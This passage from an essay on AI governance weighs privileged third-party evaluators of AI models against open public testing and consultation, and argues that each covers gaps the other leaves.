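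The debate seems to depend mainly on whether two competent auditors would reach the same answer from the same files. If they would, it matters little that nobody else can see the files. If they might well disagree, as METR and Anthropic's own researchers did over how to describe the 1.97, a critic from outside their circle can spot an assumption that neither of them thought to question. Redaction then does more damage, and a larger group of readers is more valuable.

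Some decisions also depend on whose interests should count, not on technical expertise. Examples include whether authors should have to opt out of AI training and whether every provider should assess its models for discrimination. An embedded assessor could measure how often a model reproduces a novelist's sentences, but has no more right than anyone else to speak for novelists. Moving money and attention from consultations to evaluators would leave these decisions to companies and officials. There is no evidence that this shift has happened yet, and Transluce warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public accountability.

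Open participation also has the practical advantage that nobody can cancel it all at once. Anthropic could end METR's access tomorrow, but it would find it much harder to stop thousands of people with ordinary accounts from noticing strange behaviour in Claude. These users will miss whatever happens before release, and many of their reports will be wrong, but they are the only outsiders who will remain if a company and its evaluators stop working together.

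Embedded assessors and outside testers could help each other more than they do now. An embedded assessor may be able to look up what a company did with outside testers' reports, which the testers seldom find out. The assessor could publish the share of reports that led to a change and the share of testers invited back, without revealing any prompts. None of the assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced appears to include this, although it would probably take one person a few days.
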